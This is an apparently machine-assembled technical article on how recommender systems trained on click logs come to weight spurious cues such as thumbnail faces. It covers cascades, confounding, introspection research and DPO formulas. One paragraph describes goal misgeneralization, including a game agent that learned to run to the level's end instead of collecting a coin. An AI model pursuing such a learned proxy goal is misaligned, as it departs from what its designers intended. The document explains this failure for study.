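# Spurious proxy features in recommender systems and their divergence from users' stated preferences

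## What a recommender learns from, and what users say they want

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Streaming services, shops, news sites and social networks use them. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the idea to Tapestry, a 1992 email filter from Xerox PARC that used other readers' opinions. Two years later, GroupLens automatically found like-minded "neighbours" for each reader and suggested news items that those neighbours had rated highly.

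GroupLens used ratings that people gave on purpose. Research now concentrates on what people click, watch or buy. This behavioural data is plentiful and requires no extra effort from users, but it is an indirect sign of what they want. A system trained on it can learn to rank items by features that merely accompany people's choices, such as a bright thumbnail or a place at the top of the list, which few people would give as reasons for wanting a film.

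### From catalogue to screen

An item is anything a recommender can show, such as a film, product, post or video. The catalogue is all the items a service holds. When the catalogue is very large, a service cannot run its best model on every item while the user waits, so it eliminates items in stages, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. *Multimodal Recommendation via Self-Corrective Preference Alignment* (2025) lists the usual stages as retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and re-ranking.

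In a typical recommender, according to *OneTrans-V2* (2026) from a ByteDance e-commerce team, retrieval picks thousands of items from a catalogue on the order of a billion, and pre-ranking cuts these to hundreds using a score that takes little compute per item. Ranking then orders what remains with a heavier model that uses more features, including some that combine user and item. All of this happens within a few hundred milliseconds. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, for instance to satisfy a marketing rule or make the list less repetitive.

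Display is the last step, and the service may still change the list there. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the software behind X's For You timeline gathers about 1,700 posts and scores them by predicted engagement. Before and after scoring, it removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. It then inserts ads among the remaining posts.

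The candidate set is the set of items a model scores for one request. Each stage has its own candidate set, and *UniRec* (2026) treats the difference between the pre-ranking and ranking sets as one of the main obstacles to training the two stages together. The choice set is the set of items the user saw when choosing, and it is usually far smaller. A user who never scrolled down to a film in the candidate set did not reject it.

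*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that in search, later re-ranking cannot recover a document that the first stage failed to retrieve. Retrieval also has its own objectives. In the system that *OneTrans-V2* replaces, the main retrieval channel targeted clicks and orders, while separate channels promoted discovery or advertising. So a feature with undue weight in retrieval can remove a film before the ranking model scores it, and examining only the ranking model would not reveal this.

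Newer designs merge the stages. OneRec replaces the whole cascade with a single generative model, while *OneTrans-V2* keeps the stages but runs them on one shared network. Merging the stages changes where an unwanted feature can enter, but the system still learns from the log.

### The log and the model

An exposure is one instance of a recommender showing an item to a user. A useful log has one row per exposure, recording the user, the time, the item, its place in the list, and what the user then did, such as whether they clicked, how many minutes they watched, and whether they bought or liked the item. This recorded behaviour is called engagement, and an item can receive it only if it has been shown.

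Many datasets record only what users viewed or bought. Castells and Jannach explain that an entry is usually 1 if the user viewed or bought the item and is otherwise missing. A missing entry may mean that the user passed over the item or that the service never showed it, and nobody can tell which without a record of what the service showed. Even a recorded purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item.

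Fitting a model to the log is ordinary supervised learning: the model receives examples of past choices and has to predict choices not yet observed. In a simple version, a list of numbers $x_i$ describes exposure $i$ (genre, running time, the user's history, the place in the list), and $y_i$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. A logistic model turns the description into a probability of a click,

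$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b \cdot x_i}},$$

where $b$ holds one weight for each feature. Training searches for the weights that make this penalty smallest:

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big].$$

The penalty is large when the model assigned a low probability to what happened. It depends only on clicks and predicted clicks, not on why anyone clicked, so a feature can gain weight even if it is nobody's reason for clicking.

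Large services usually predict several kinds of engagement and add up the predictions. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstruct the ranker that X made public in 2023. Its final score for a post is $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one percentage point of reply probability added as much to the score as 27 points of like probability. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply to 5. Li and Gao distinguish estimating $p_k$, a forecast that more data can improve, from setting $w_k$, which is the platform's judgement of what a reaction is worth. No amount of click data can show whether that judgement matches what users want.

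Outsiders can rarely inspect all this. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's 2025 code where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The ranking and filtering components were among the hardest to inspect. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the 2026 version replaced the features engineers had written by hand with a neural network that infers relevance from each user's engagement history. Without a list of features to read, an investigator has to vary the inputs and observe how the ranking changes.

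The log also depends on the model that came before it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a simple example in which a service fits a logistic model to past data and puts an item among the top recommendations only if the prediction exceeds 0.5. If the model wrongly gives a good film 0.4, the film stays out of the top recommendations and gets few or no clicks, so the next round of training has little data to correct the mistake.

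The same feedback loop can bias evaluation as well as training. Only recommended items receive feedback, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) observes, so test data that includes this feedback is biased too. A model can then look accurate because the test covers mostly items that an earlier version had ranked highly. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that anyone estimating users' preferences has to account for the influence of the recommendations themselves.

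### Preferences, reasons and cues

Revealed preference, a term from economics, is what a person's choices suggest they prefer. Stated preference is what they say they want when asked. *Compass* (2026) argues that the two can differ on social media because well-documented cognitive biases affect clicks, watch time and likes. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models the difference mathematically, with one table for users' true preferences and another for the preferences a platform infers from their behaviour.

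*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the categories that 698 news readers had declared as interests with the categories they went on to click. The most-clicked category was among the declared ones for 77% of users, compared with 62% when the declared sets were shuffled. Overlap between the full sets (categories in both, divided by categories in either) averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. The declared interests therefore carry some information about what users click, but not a great deal.

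A low overlap does not show which side is wrong. Someone who declares an interest in politics and clicks on football may have been drawn in by a headline, or may have forgotten to mention football. The gap also has causes outside the user. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) combined surveys of young American adults with feed-design tasks. It connects the gap to a market in which platforms profit from engagement and users have little power to intervene.

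Neither clicks nor survey answers can therefore serve as the whole standard. A reason, here, is a feature of an item that a user gives, or would accept on reflection, as a ground for choosing it. Vendrov and Nixon use a similar idea in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which calls for recommenders that serve what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. An item's true value is how good it is for the user by the user's own reasons, whatever score the model gives it.

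A cue is a visible feature of an item or its placement that can affect a user's choice without being one of the user's reasons for it. A spurious proxy is a feature that a model relies on because it correlates with users' choices, though it is not one of their reasons. A feature can be one without being the other. For example, a bright thumbnail may sway viewers while the model gives it no weight, and a model may rely on a studio's internal catalogue number that no viewer has seen.

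"Spurious" is a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that a feature has no effect. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They reject that reading, saying that a spurious feature may well influence people's choices but should not determine what the trained system does. However, their proofs assume that changing the spurious features leaves people's preferences unchanged. That assumption is fair for people's considered reasons, but it is false for clicks whenever a spurious cue changes what people click on.

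Suppose a film service has a user who chooses films for their plots. The log describes each film's plot and records whether its thumbnail shows a face and where it appears in the list. Clicks correlate with all three.

The face on the thumbnail may matter because faces catch the eye. Or the service's designers may tend to put faces on the thumbnails of character dramas, whose plots happen to suit this user. In that case the kind of film is a confounder, a factor that influences both the feature and the choice and so makes them correlated without either causing the other. A film's place in the list also depends on an earlier model, which put the films it scored highly at the top, where people are more likely to look. As long as plot, face and place are correlated, a model can give weight to any of them and predict clicks about equally well. If it gives some weight to faces, the next list will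 have more faces near the top, and faces and clicks will be more strongly correlated in the next log.

### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned feature

Suppose the service's lists fill up with faces. One possibility is that faces do raise clicks, the model learned this correctly, and the fault lies in choosing clicks as the thing to maximise. Vendrov and Nixon made this criticism of the big commercial recommenders, arguing that clicks, time spent and daily active users are easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. In 2021, prompted by a reader, they added a note that the evidence tying recommenders to concrete harms was weak and speculative, though they did not think their main argument depended on it. The concern may also apply to other commercial metrics. The headline result in *OneTrans-V2* is a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold, which does not measure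 whether buyers were glad of what they bought.

The model can also learn the wrong feature even when the service has chosen the right training target. For example, if a service trains on users' own careful verdicts on plots, but nearly every well-plotted film in the training data has a face on its thumbnail, the model may learn to favour faces. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe this type of failure in AI systems generally, where a system with a correct specification still learns a goal that works well in training and badly in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts how a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to go to the end of the level instead, because the two were closely correlated during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that such failures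 tend to arise when several objectives produce similar behaviour on the training data and differ only elsewhere. According to Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, more examples of the same kind do not help, because the fault is in the pattern of the data and not in its amount.

The two faults need different repairs. If clicks were the wrong target, even a model that predicts them perfectly will keep recommending on the basis of faces, so the service has to change what it rewards. If clicks were the right target, changing it won't help, and the model instead needs training examples in which face and plot vary independently.

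A click log can contain both faults. An exchange beneath *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of work by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, shows how easily people talk past each other about them. The post concerns data whose labels perfectly follow an answer's true quality, but where the model still gives weight to how good the answer looks. A commenter was worried about labels that themselves follow the looks. The film service has both problems, since the user clicks on some films because of the face, and faces are also correlated with the films the user chooses for their plots. Later sections deal with both.

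An investigator examining a suspect recommender first sets the standard for calling a feature a spurious proxy. For a face, this means deciding whether it could be one of this user's reasons for choosing a film. The investigator then searches for proxies and measures how far the rankings depart from what users say they want. A small gap on a few familiar films proves little, so the investigator repeats the measurement on many more items, including plenty where face and plot do not go together. A correction is worth trying only after these steps, and the corrected system has to go through the same tests.

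## Deciding whether a feature is a spurious proxy

Whether a recommender is wrong to give weight to faces on thumbnails depends on how a face affects a viewer's choice and whether the viewer would want faces to count.

### Three ways a feature can go with choice

Some features correlate with users' choices without causing them. Suppose the film service adds its biggest titles on Fridays. Films that arrived on a Friday then get more clicks, and a model that takes arrival date as an input will give weight to Fridays, even though viewers don't know or care when a film arrived.

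Other features do cause viewers to choose a film, but the viewers would not accept them as reasons for the choice. For example, a face on a thumbnail can make someone click on a film even if they think a face is no reason to pick one.

Tacit taste is easy to mistake for the effect of a cue because the viewer never mentions it. For example, a viewer says she chooses films for their plots, yet she regularly picks films with long, quiet scenes over faster films with similar plots. When someone points this out, she recognises the taste and is glad the service took it into account. Slow pace is one of her reasons, even though she had never put it into words.

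Friday arrivals and faces are spurious proxies for this viewer's preferences, but slow pace is not. An investigator who treated every unmentioned feature as spurious would remove slow pace too, and the viewer would get worse recommendations by her own standards.

A feature can be a spurious proxy for one user but not for another. If a thumbnail shows the face of an actor a viewer follows, the face tells her something she considers a reason to watch. It gives no such information to a viewer who has never heard of the actor.

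### Three questions to ask about a feature

A service can test whether a feature affects what people choose by changing only that feature. For example, it can show viewers the same film in the same place in the list, with a face on the thumbnail for a random half of them and no face for the rest. Because the assignment is random, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a gap in click rates too large for chance is the effect of the face.

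Suppose 5% of viewers click without the face and 6% click with it. With 20,000 viewers in each group, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 0.23 percentage points, so a one-point gap is strong evidence of an effect. With 500 in each group, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the test could easily miss the effect. A small test that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

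The two thumbnails also have to contain the same information about the film. Replacing an actor's face with a landscape removes the information that the actor is in the film, so the test would mix the effect of a visual cue with the effect of a reason to watch. Clicks can also change without a change in how much people like the film. Evidence from hotel rankings suggests that position affects what people look at more than what they like.

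If the viewer's choice doesn't change when the feature does, that isn't enough to call the feature spurious. The investigator also has to check whether the viewer could have perceived the feature when choosing. A good ending can't affect a first click because the viewer hasn't seen it yet, but most people would count it as a reason to choose a film.

One test is whether the user accepts the feature as a reason when told about it. The investigator shows her the pattern in her own choices and asks whether she wants the service to take it into account. This differs from asking what made her click, because she may not know that and still be sure that she doesn't want films picked for their faces.

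Another test is whether the feature predicts satisfaction after use. The service asks people who watched a film whether it was worth their time, and compares the answers for otherwise similar films with and without the feature. For thumbnails, the relevant answers come from the extra viewers who clicked because the thumbnail showed a face, since most people who clicked on that version would have clicked anyway.

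Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the click rates without and with the face, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the average satisfaction of those who clicked. If the face attracts some viewers, puts nobody off and doesn't itself change how much anyone enjoys the film, the average satisfaction of the extra viewers is

$$s_{\text{extra}} = \frac{c_1 s_1 - c_0 s_0}{c_1 - c_0}.$$

Suppose that clicks rise from 5% to 6% and average satisfaction falls from 4.0 to 3.8 out of 5. The extra viewers then averaged $(6 \times 3.8 - 5 \times 4.0)/1 = 2.8$, so the people drawn in by the face were much less happy with the film than the others, even though the overall average fell by only 0.2.

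In the simplest cases the answers look like this:

| Feature | Does choice change with it? | Does the user accept it? | Does it predict satisfaction? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday arrival | No | No | No | Spurious proxy |
| Face on the thumbnail | Yes | No | No | Spurious proxy |
| Slow pace | Yes | Yes, once told | Yes | Tacit taste |

A viewer's stated reasons won't always match what she enjoys. She may accept a famous cast as a reason for choosing a film and be disappointed every time. The cast is still one of her reasons, so it isn't a spurious proxy, though she may change her mind when she sees how her choices turned out. A harder case is a viewer who insists she doesn't like sentimental endings, yet keeps choosing films that appear to have them and enjoys them. Whether to believe her depends partly on how well people know their own reasons.

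### How well people know their own reasons

The classic evidence that people have a poor understanding of their reasons for choosing something comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). Posing as consumer researchers in shops, they asked passers-by which of several garments was the best quality. In one study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favoured garments on the right, and people preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

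Other experiments by Nisbett and Wilson found the opposite error. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

People could also reverse cause and effect when they explain their preferences. Students who watched a teacher behave coldly in a filmed interview mostly found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, while students who saw him behave warmly mostly found them attractive. The first group then said that these traits had made them dislike him. This is a reason for the satisfaction survey to ask whether a film was worth watching rather than which of its features were good, because someone who disliked the film may mark down everything in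 it.

The studies can't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life, since Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong in them. They added that their attempt to select such situations had mostly failed. Most of the influences they expected to find had no effect, and many factors they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. They found the position effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of the garments.

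Their conclusion is also milder than the title suggests. They held that people accurately report an influence on their behaviour when it is noticeable and a plausible cause, and otherwise rely on general ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. If so, viewers should be fairly good at reporting how a plot influenced their choice, but bad at reporting the effect of an item's position in the list.

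Smith and Miller (1978) criticised even this version in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*. They objected to the statistical tests and the definition of causality, and argued that no finding could refute the thesis as stated. They also thought the thesis was convenient for attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour. The theory had predicted that changes in people's explanations would change what they did, but some experiments had found the changes in behaviour without changes in the explanations people gave. If people can't report such processes, those results don't count against the theory.

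Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective. They argued that the new data could not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about how participants ought to respond. The stocking study contains a fairly obvious hint, because someone asked to pick the best of four pairs will assume that the pairs differ.

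The four-to-one ratio shows that position affected some shoppers, but not which ones. About a quarter would have picked the right-most pair without any position effect, and a shopper who took the left-most pair and denied that position mattered may well have been right. Likewise, the thumbnail experiment measures an average effect for a group, which an investigator cannot use to contradict one viewer's account of one click.

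*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a more recent reply in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the stocking study tests the wrong thing because sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. Position helped cause the shoppers' decisions, but the shoppers could introspect the deciding itself, which might include comparing two pairs and feeling that one was finer. The article adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with looking back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introspection in the usual sense concerns mental life that is going on now or has only just passed, so a shopper who explains a finished choice may be doing something else.

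Even if this is right, it doesn't help the investigator much with causes, because a shopper may have introspected her decision perfectly and still be unable to say whether position swayed it. But the three questions don't require her to. The investigator finds the causes by experiment, and the user says only which of them she is willing to count as reasons. The stocking shoppers were probably quite good at that. Their denials were poor evidence of what had influenced their choices, but their worried glances suggest that they found it absurd to judge stockings by position, which is what the second question is meant to find out.

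### Reasons for choices people did not make

The second question has a different weakness, because people may accept whatever pattern the investigator shows them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

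Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 switched trials, and in no more than 26% by any measure. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. People explained their supposed choice of a switched face with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they explained their real choices. Some explanations named features that only the switched face had. Others clearly referred to the original face, so the real choice sometimes still influenced the explanation. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they believed no research programme had taken up. An advantage of the method is that it can show when an individual gives a reason that cannot be right.

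Choice blindness experiments may not show that people fail to notice the switch. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) repeated the procedure on a computer with 41 people. They picked the photograph they thought had the higher beauty rating, and on eight trials each they were then shown the one they had not picked. They reported 56.4% of the switches at the time. The experimenters then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. Counting both kinds of report, participants identified 92.1% of the switches, and they wrongly picked out few unswitched pairs. Their pupils also widened more at switched pictures than at unswitched ones, even when they did not report the switch.

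Ten people never spoke up during the task, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. The setting evidently affects what people are willing to report. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that participants reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

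These results are encouraging about introspection, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence that a viewer has the taste she is explaining. Eight of the ten silent participants in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. People will apparently explain a choice they know wasn't theirs if the situation seems to call for it.

An investigator can guard against this by including false patterns among the true ones. Suppose the investigator also tells the viewer who likes slow films that she favours films set at sea, when she does not. If she accepts this pattern as readily as the one about slow scenes, her agreement is weak evidence for either. The investigator should also tell her beforehand that some of the patterns may be wrong and ask her to point out any that are.

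### What people can report about their own weights

People report what influenced their choices much more accurately when the features are in plain view. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with a total of 1,144 people. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. Some chose between hypothetical homes to rent. Others chose between real films described by features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked.

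The researchers fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate how much weight the person had given each attribute. They allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone, because earlier work had wrongly assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Excluding people who used a single attribute, whose weights were easy to report, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

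Morris and colleagues tested whether participants had worked out their weights just by watching themselves choose. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for guessing the weights accurately. The choosers were still more accurate, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Demographic similarity between observer and chooser made no difference to the observer's accuracy. These results suggest that people know something about their own choices that outside observers can't see, though the researchers did not claim to have proved direct introspection.

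These results show that people's reports and choices largely agree under favourable conditions, but not that reports are better evidence, because the researchers took the weights fitted to choices as the truth. The experimenters varied the attributes themselves, so the model could separate their effects in a way that an ordinary click log often doesn't allow. They also listed the attributes in a table. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of less explicit influences, and suggest testing subtle visual cues in future. The finding doesn't conflict with the stocking study, because plot in a labelled table is a noticeable and plausible reason for a choice, unlike the position of a pair of stockings.

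Accuracy varied widely between people, from near perfect to worse than chance, and no measured trait explained much of the variation. People may also find it harder to report on their food choices. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) studied 471 people choosing between foods and found that only 12.9% named the same top factor as the one estimated from their choices. Guessing among the nine attributes would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch could come from noise in the estimates.

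### When choice is the better evidence

There is still a good case for trusting people's choices over their survey answers. A survey can only ask about features that someone has named, while a viewer choosing a film can respond to anything she notices about it. She may love slow films without having a word for what they share. She can also claim a taste for documentaries that she would never spend an evening watching. And if people explain their choices with whatever sounds plausible, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did, a recommender built on their explanations will favour features that don't affect their enjoyment and miss some that do. Surveys that ask feed users about particular posts avoid some of these problems, but they can cover only a small part of a catalogue.

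This argument fits tacit taste, because the viewer's choices contain information about slow pace that her answers lack, and she endorses it when she sees it. It doesn't fit Friday arrivals, because a log of choices alone can't show whether a feature caused a click or merely accompanied it. It also doesn't fit the face on the thumbnail, which does attract the viewer's clicks, because she doesn't endorse that attraction.

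The stocking study shows this, although people usually cite it only against self-reports. The four pairs were identical, so the shoppers' tendency to choose the right-most pair was as misleading about the stockings as their explanations were. A model trained on those choices would still learn to rank the right-most pair far above the left-most.

The problem persists when real money is at stake. Schilbach (2020), in the MIT lecture slides *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, describes a 2003 experiment with business students. The experimenters asked whether they would buy each of several products, such as wine and computer keyboards, at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students could end up buying at a randomly drawn price, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. Those with numbers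 above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the lowest numbers offered $16.09 on average, and the fifth with the highest offered $55.64.

The same researchers then asked people how much money they would want for listening to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first figure again moved the answers, but people consistently wanted more for longer noises, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Schilbach interprets this to mean that people don't quite know what such a thing is worth to them but do know how the amounts should relate to one another. If film choices work similarly, a viewer's choice between two equally prominent films with similar thumbnails is decent evidence about her taste. Comparing clicks on a film at the top of the list with clicks on one further down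 gives much weaker evidence.

The remaining case is the viewer who denies liking sentimental endings. Suppose experiments show that she chooses films because they promise such an ending, and that she is reliably satisfied afterwards. The investigator should show her this evidence and ask again, since she may have been embarrassed or may not have noticed the pattern. If she thinks it over and still says no, a sentimental ending isn't one of her reasons, and a model that relies on it is using a spurious proxy even though she enjoys the results. Someone who cares only about satisfaction will find this perverse, but under the standard used here the user's considered judgement decides the question, even if she misses some films she would have liked.

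## How training on choices gives weight to features that are not reasons

A film service can come to favour faces on thumbnails even if no viewer ever clicks because of a face. Suppose its catalogue holds 1,000 films, half of them with good plots. The designers put a face on the thumbnails of 80% of the good-plot films and 20% of the others. Viewers click on 50% of the good-plot films they see and 10% of the rest, whatever the thumbnail shows. If the service shows each film once, it can expect these clicks:

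| Films | With a face | Clicks | Without a face | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plot | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Other | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A model with no data on plots can learn only from the bottom row, so it correctly predicts a 42% chance of a click for films with a face and 18% for films without one. A service that showed only films with faces would therefore get clicks on 42% of them, compared with 30% if it picked films at random. But the faces don't cause the clicks, so if the designers added a face to every thumbnail, viewers would still click on 30% of the films.

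### When the model lacks the real reason

A logistic choice model with one reason and one cue looks like this:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_r r + b_c c.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a click, $r$ is 1 if the film has a good plot, and $c$ is 1 if the thumbnail has a face. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a click. A good plot adds the weight $b_r$ to it, and a face adds the weight $b_c$.

With correct data on plots and a large log, training gives $b_r = 2.20$ and $b_c = 0$. Good-plot films get clicks half the time with or without a face, so the face doesn't help predict clicks once the model has the plot data. Without the plot term, $b_c$ rises to 1.19, so the model multiplies the odds of a click by about 3.3 when there is a face.

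Most services are somewhere in between, with some data on plots that is partly wrong. Suppose reviewers label each film's plot as good or not, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the thumbnail. The weights then depend on how often the reviewers are right:

| Data on plots | Weight on the plot label | Weight on the face |
|---|---|---|
| Every label right | 2.20 | 0 |
| 95% of labels right | 1.73 | 0.36 |
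| 80% of labels right | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| No labels | none | 1.19 |

Even when the labels are 95% accurate, the face keeps almost a third of the weight it has without labels, because it helps predict which labels are wrong. Among films whose plots the reviewers labelled as not good, about 17% of those with a face actually have good plots, compared with about 1% of those without. When the labels are 80% accurate, they predict plot quality exactly as well as the face does, and the model weights the two equally. So weight on a cue doesn't show that the cue affects anyone, even if the model also includes the reason.

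For click rates the arithmetic is simpler. If a face changes every film's click rate by the same number of points, the gap between films with and without faces is

$$\text{gap} = \text{effect of the face} + \text{effect of a good plot} \times \text{difference in the share of good plots}.$$

In the example, this is $0 + 40 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 24$ points. If faces really added 5 points, the gap would be 29, and most of it would still come from plots. If the designers had instead used faces only for films with weak plots, the model would have made the opposite error and learned to rank films with faces lower.

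### Confounding and the back-door path

Plot is a confounder here, because it influences both the thumbnail and the click. A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect, so this one has an arrow from plot to face and another from plot to click. No arrow goes from face to click, but a path still connects them:

$$\text{face} \leftarrow \text{plot} \rightarrow \text{click}.$$

Statisticians call this a back-door path, because it leaves the face through an arrow that points into it. It makes faces and clicks correlate without any effect of one on the other. To block it, the service compares films with equally good plots and then averages over the catalogue:

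$$P(\text{click} \mid do(\text{face})) = \sum_{\text{plot}} P(\text{click} \mid \text{face}, \text{plot})\, P(\text{plot}).$$

The $do$ means that the thumbnail is set by someone, as in an experiment, rather than observed in the log. The sum is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 30\%$ both with and without a face. The raw figure of 42% is higher because it weights good plots by their 80% share of films with faces instead of their 50% share of the catalogue.

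Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, accept that recommenders can in principle avoid this problem, because a service can record every piece of information its software used to choose an item. But they argue that ordinary engineering practice removes this protection. A model can safely leave out a feature that affects clicks if the feature never affected which items the service showed. If an earlier version of the system used the feature to pick items, however, leaving it out is harmful, because the feature then lies on a back-door path between the item and the click.

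Suppose the film service picks films by the viewer's favourite genre, and for a while also uses the time of day. It shows more long films in the evening, when viewers click more on everything. The engineers then drop time of day to simplify the model and retrain it on the latest log. In that log, long films were shown mostly in the evening, so they appear to attract clicks, and the service starts recommending them at lunchtime.

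Merkov and colleagues simulated this sequence with two features of five values each, ten possible items and 400,000 samples. The click rate fell the day after the engineers dropped the feature, although the same training procedure had worked before. The rate recovered the next day because the model trained only on the previous day's log, and the dropped feature had not influenced what the service showed that day.

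An A/B test can make the damage last. The service gives one group of users version A and another group version B, then compares the results. If B uses an extra feature and both versions train on the combined log, A learns from recommendations that depended on a feature it doesn't have. In the simulation, A performed worse for as long as the test ran, so the comparison makes B's extra feature look more valuable than it is. Training each version on its own log solves the problem but leaves each with less data.

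Confounding can also arise when separate teams build parts of the system. One team may predict clicks and another may predict purchases after a click, and the service multiplies the two predictions to choose an item. If the teams use different features, each model omits something that influenced which items the service showed. The purchase team has good reason to use fewer features, because its log contains only exposures that led to a click and a large model could overfit it. Merkov and colleagues recommend first fitting a single model with all the features. If the running system has to be simpler, engineers can then search for the simple selection rule that does best according to the full model.

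The evidence for these effects comes from simulations, so it doesn't show how many clicks real services lose. The proposed repair can also correct only for what the log contains. It would correct for the time of day, which the service's own software used, but not for the face in the thumbnail, because the designer who chose the thumbnail knew the plot and the log may contain no trace of that knowledge.

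### Two routes when a model learns from pairs

Some recommenders learn from pairs of items, one the user chose and one the user passed over. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from work on language models. It raises the probability of the chosen item relative to the other, and compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model so that training doesn't change the model too much.

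Moya and colleagues analysed DPO for a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two items. For each pair, let $d_r$ be how much better the chosen film's plot is and $d_c$ how much more of the cue it has. The penalty for the pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_r d_r + w_c d_c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

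where $w_r$ and $w_c$ are the changes in the two weights during training and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. As long as the differences in score are small, $\sigma$ is close to a straight line and the final weights have an exact formula. With one reason and one cue it becomes

$$w_c = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{S_{rr}\, m_c - S_{rc}\, m_r}{S_{rr} S_{cc} - S_{rc}^2}.$$

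Here $m_r$ and $m_c$ are the averages of $d_r$ and $d_c$ over all pairs, $S_{rr}$ and $S_{cc}$ are the averages of their squares, and $S_{rc}$ is the average of their product.

A cue can gain weight because it is more common on average among chosen items, which makes $m_c$ differ from zero. For instance, the service may tend to put films with faces at the top of the list, where viewers choose more often. The cue then starts to gain weight at the first training step, even if faces have no correlation with plots.

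A cue can also gain weight because it correlates with the reason across pairs, which makes $S_{rc}$ differ from zero. This can happen even when chosen and rejected films have faces equally often, so that $m_c$ is zero. A positive correlation then makes $w_c$ negative, and the model lowers a film's score for having a face even though the viewer doesn't care about faces.

Balancing the data so that faces are equally common on both sides is therefore not enough. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which aims to teach language models new facts without also teaching them a writing style, reweights its training pairs until the average difference in style is zero. According to the paper, the model can still learn style through correlation whenever facts and style correlate across pairs, and the method relies on limiting the amount of training to keep that effect small.

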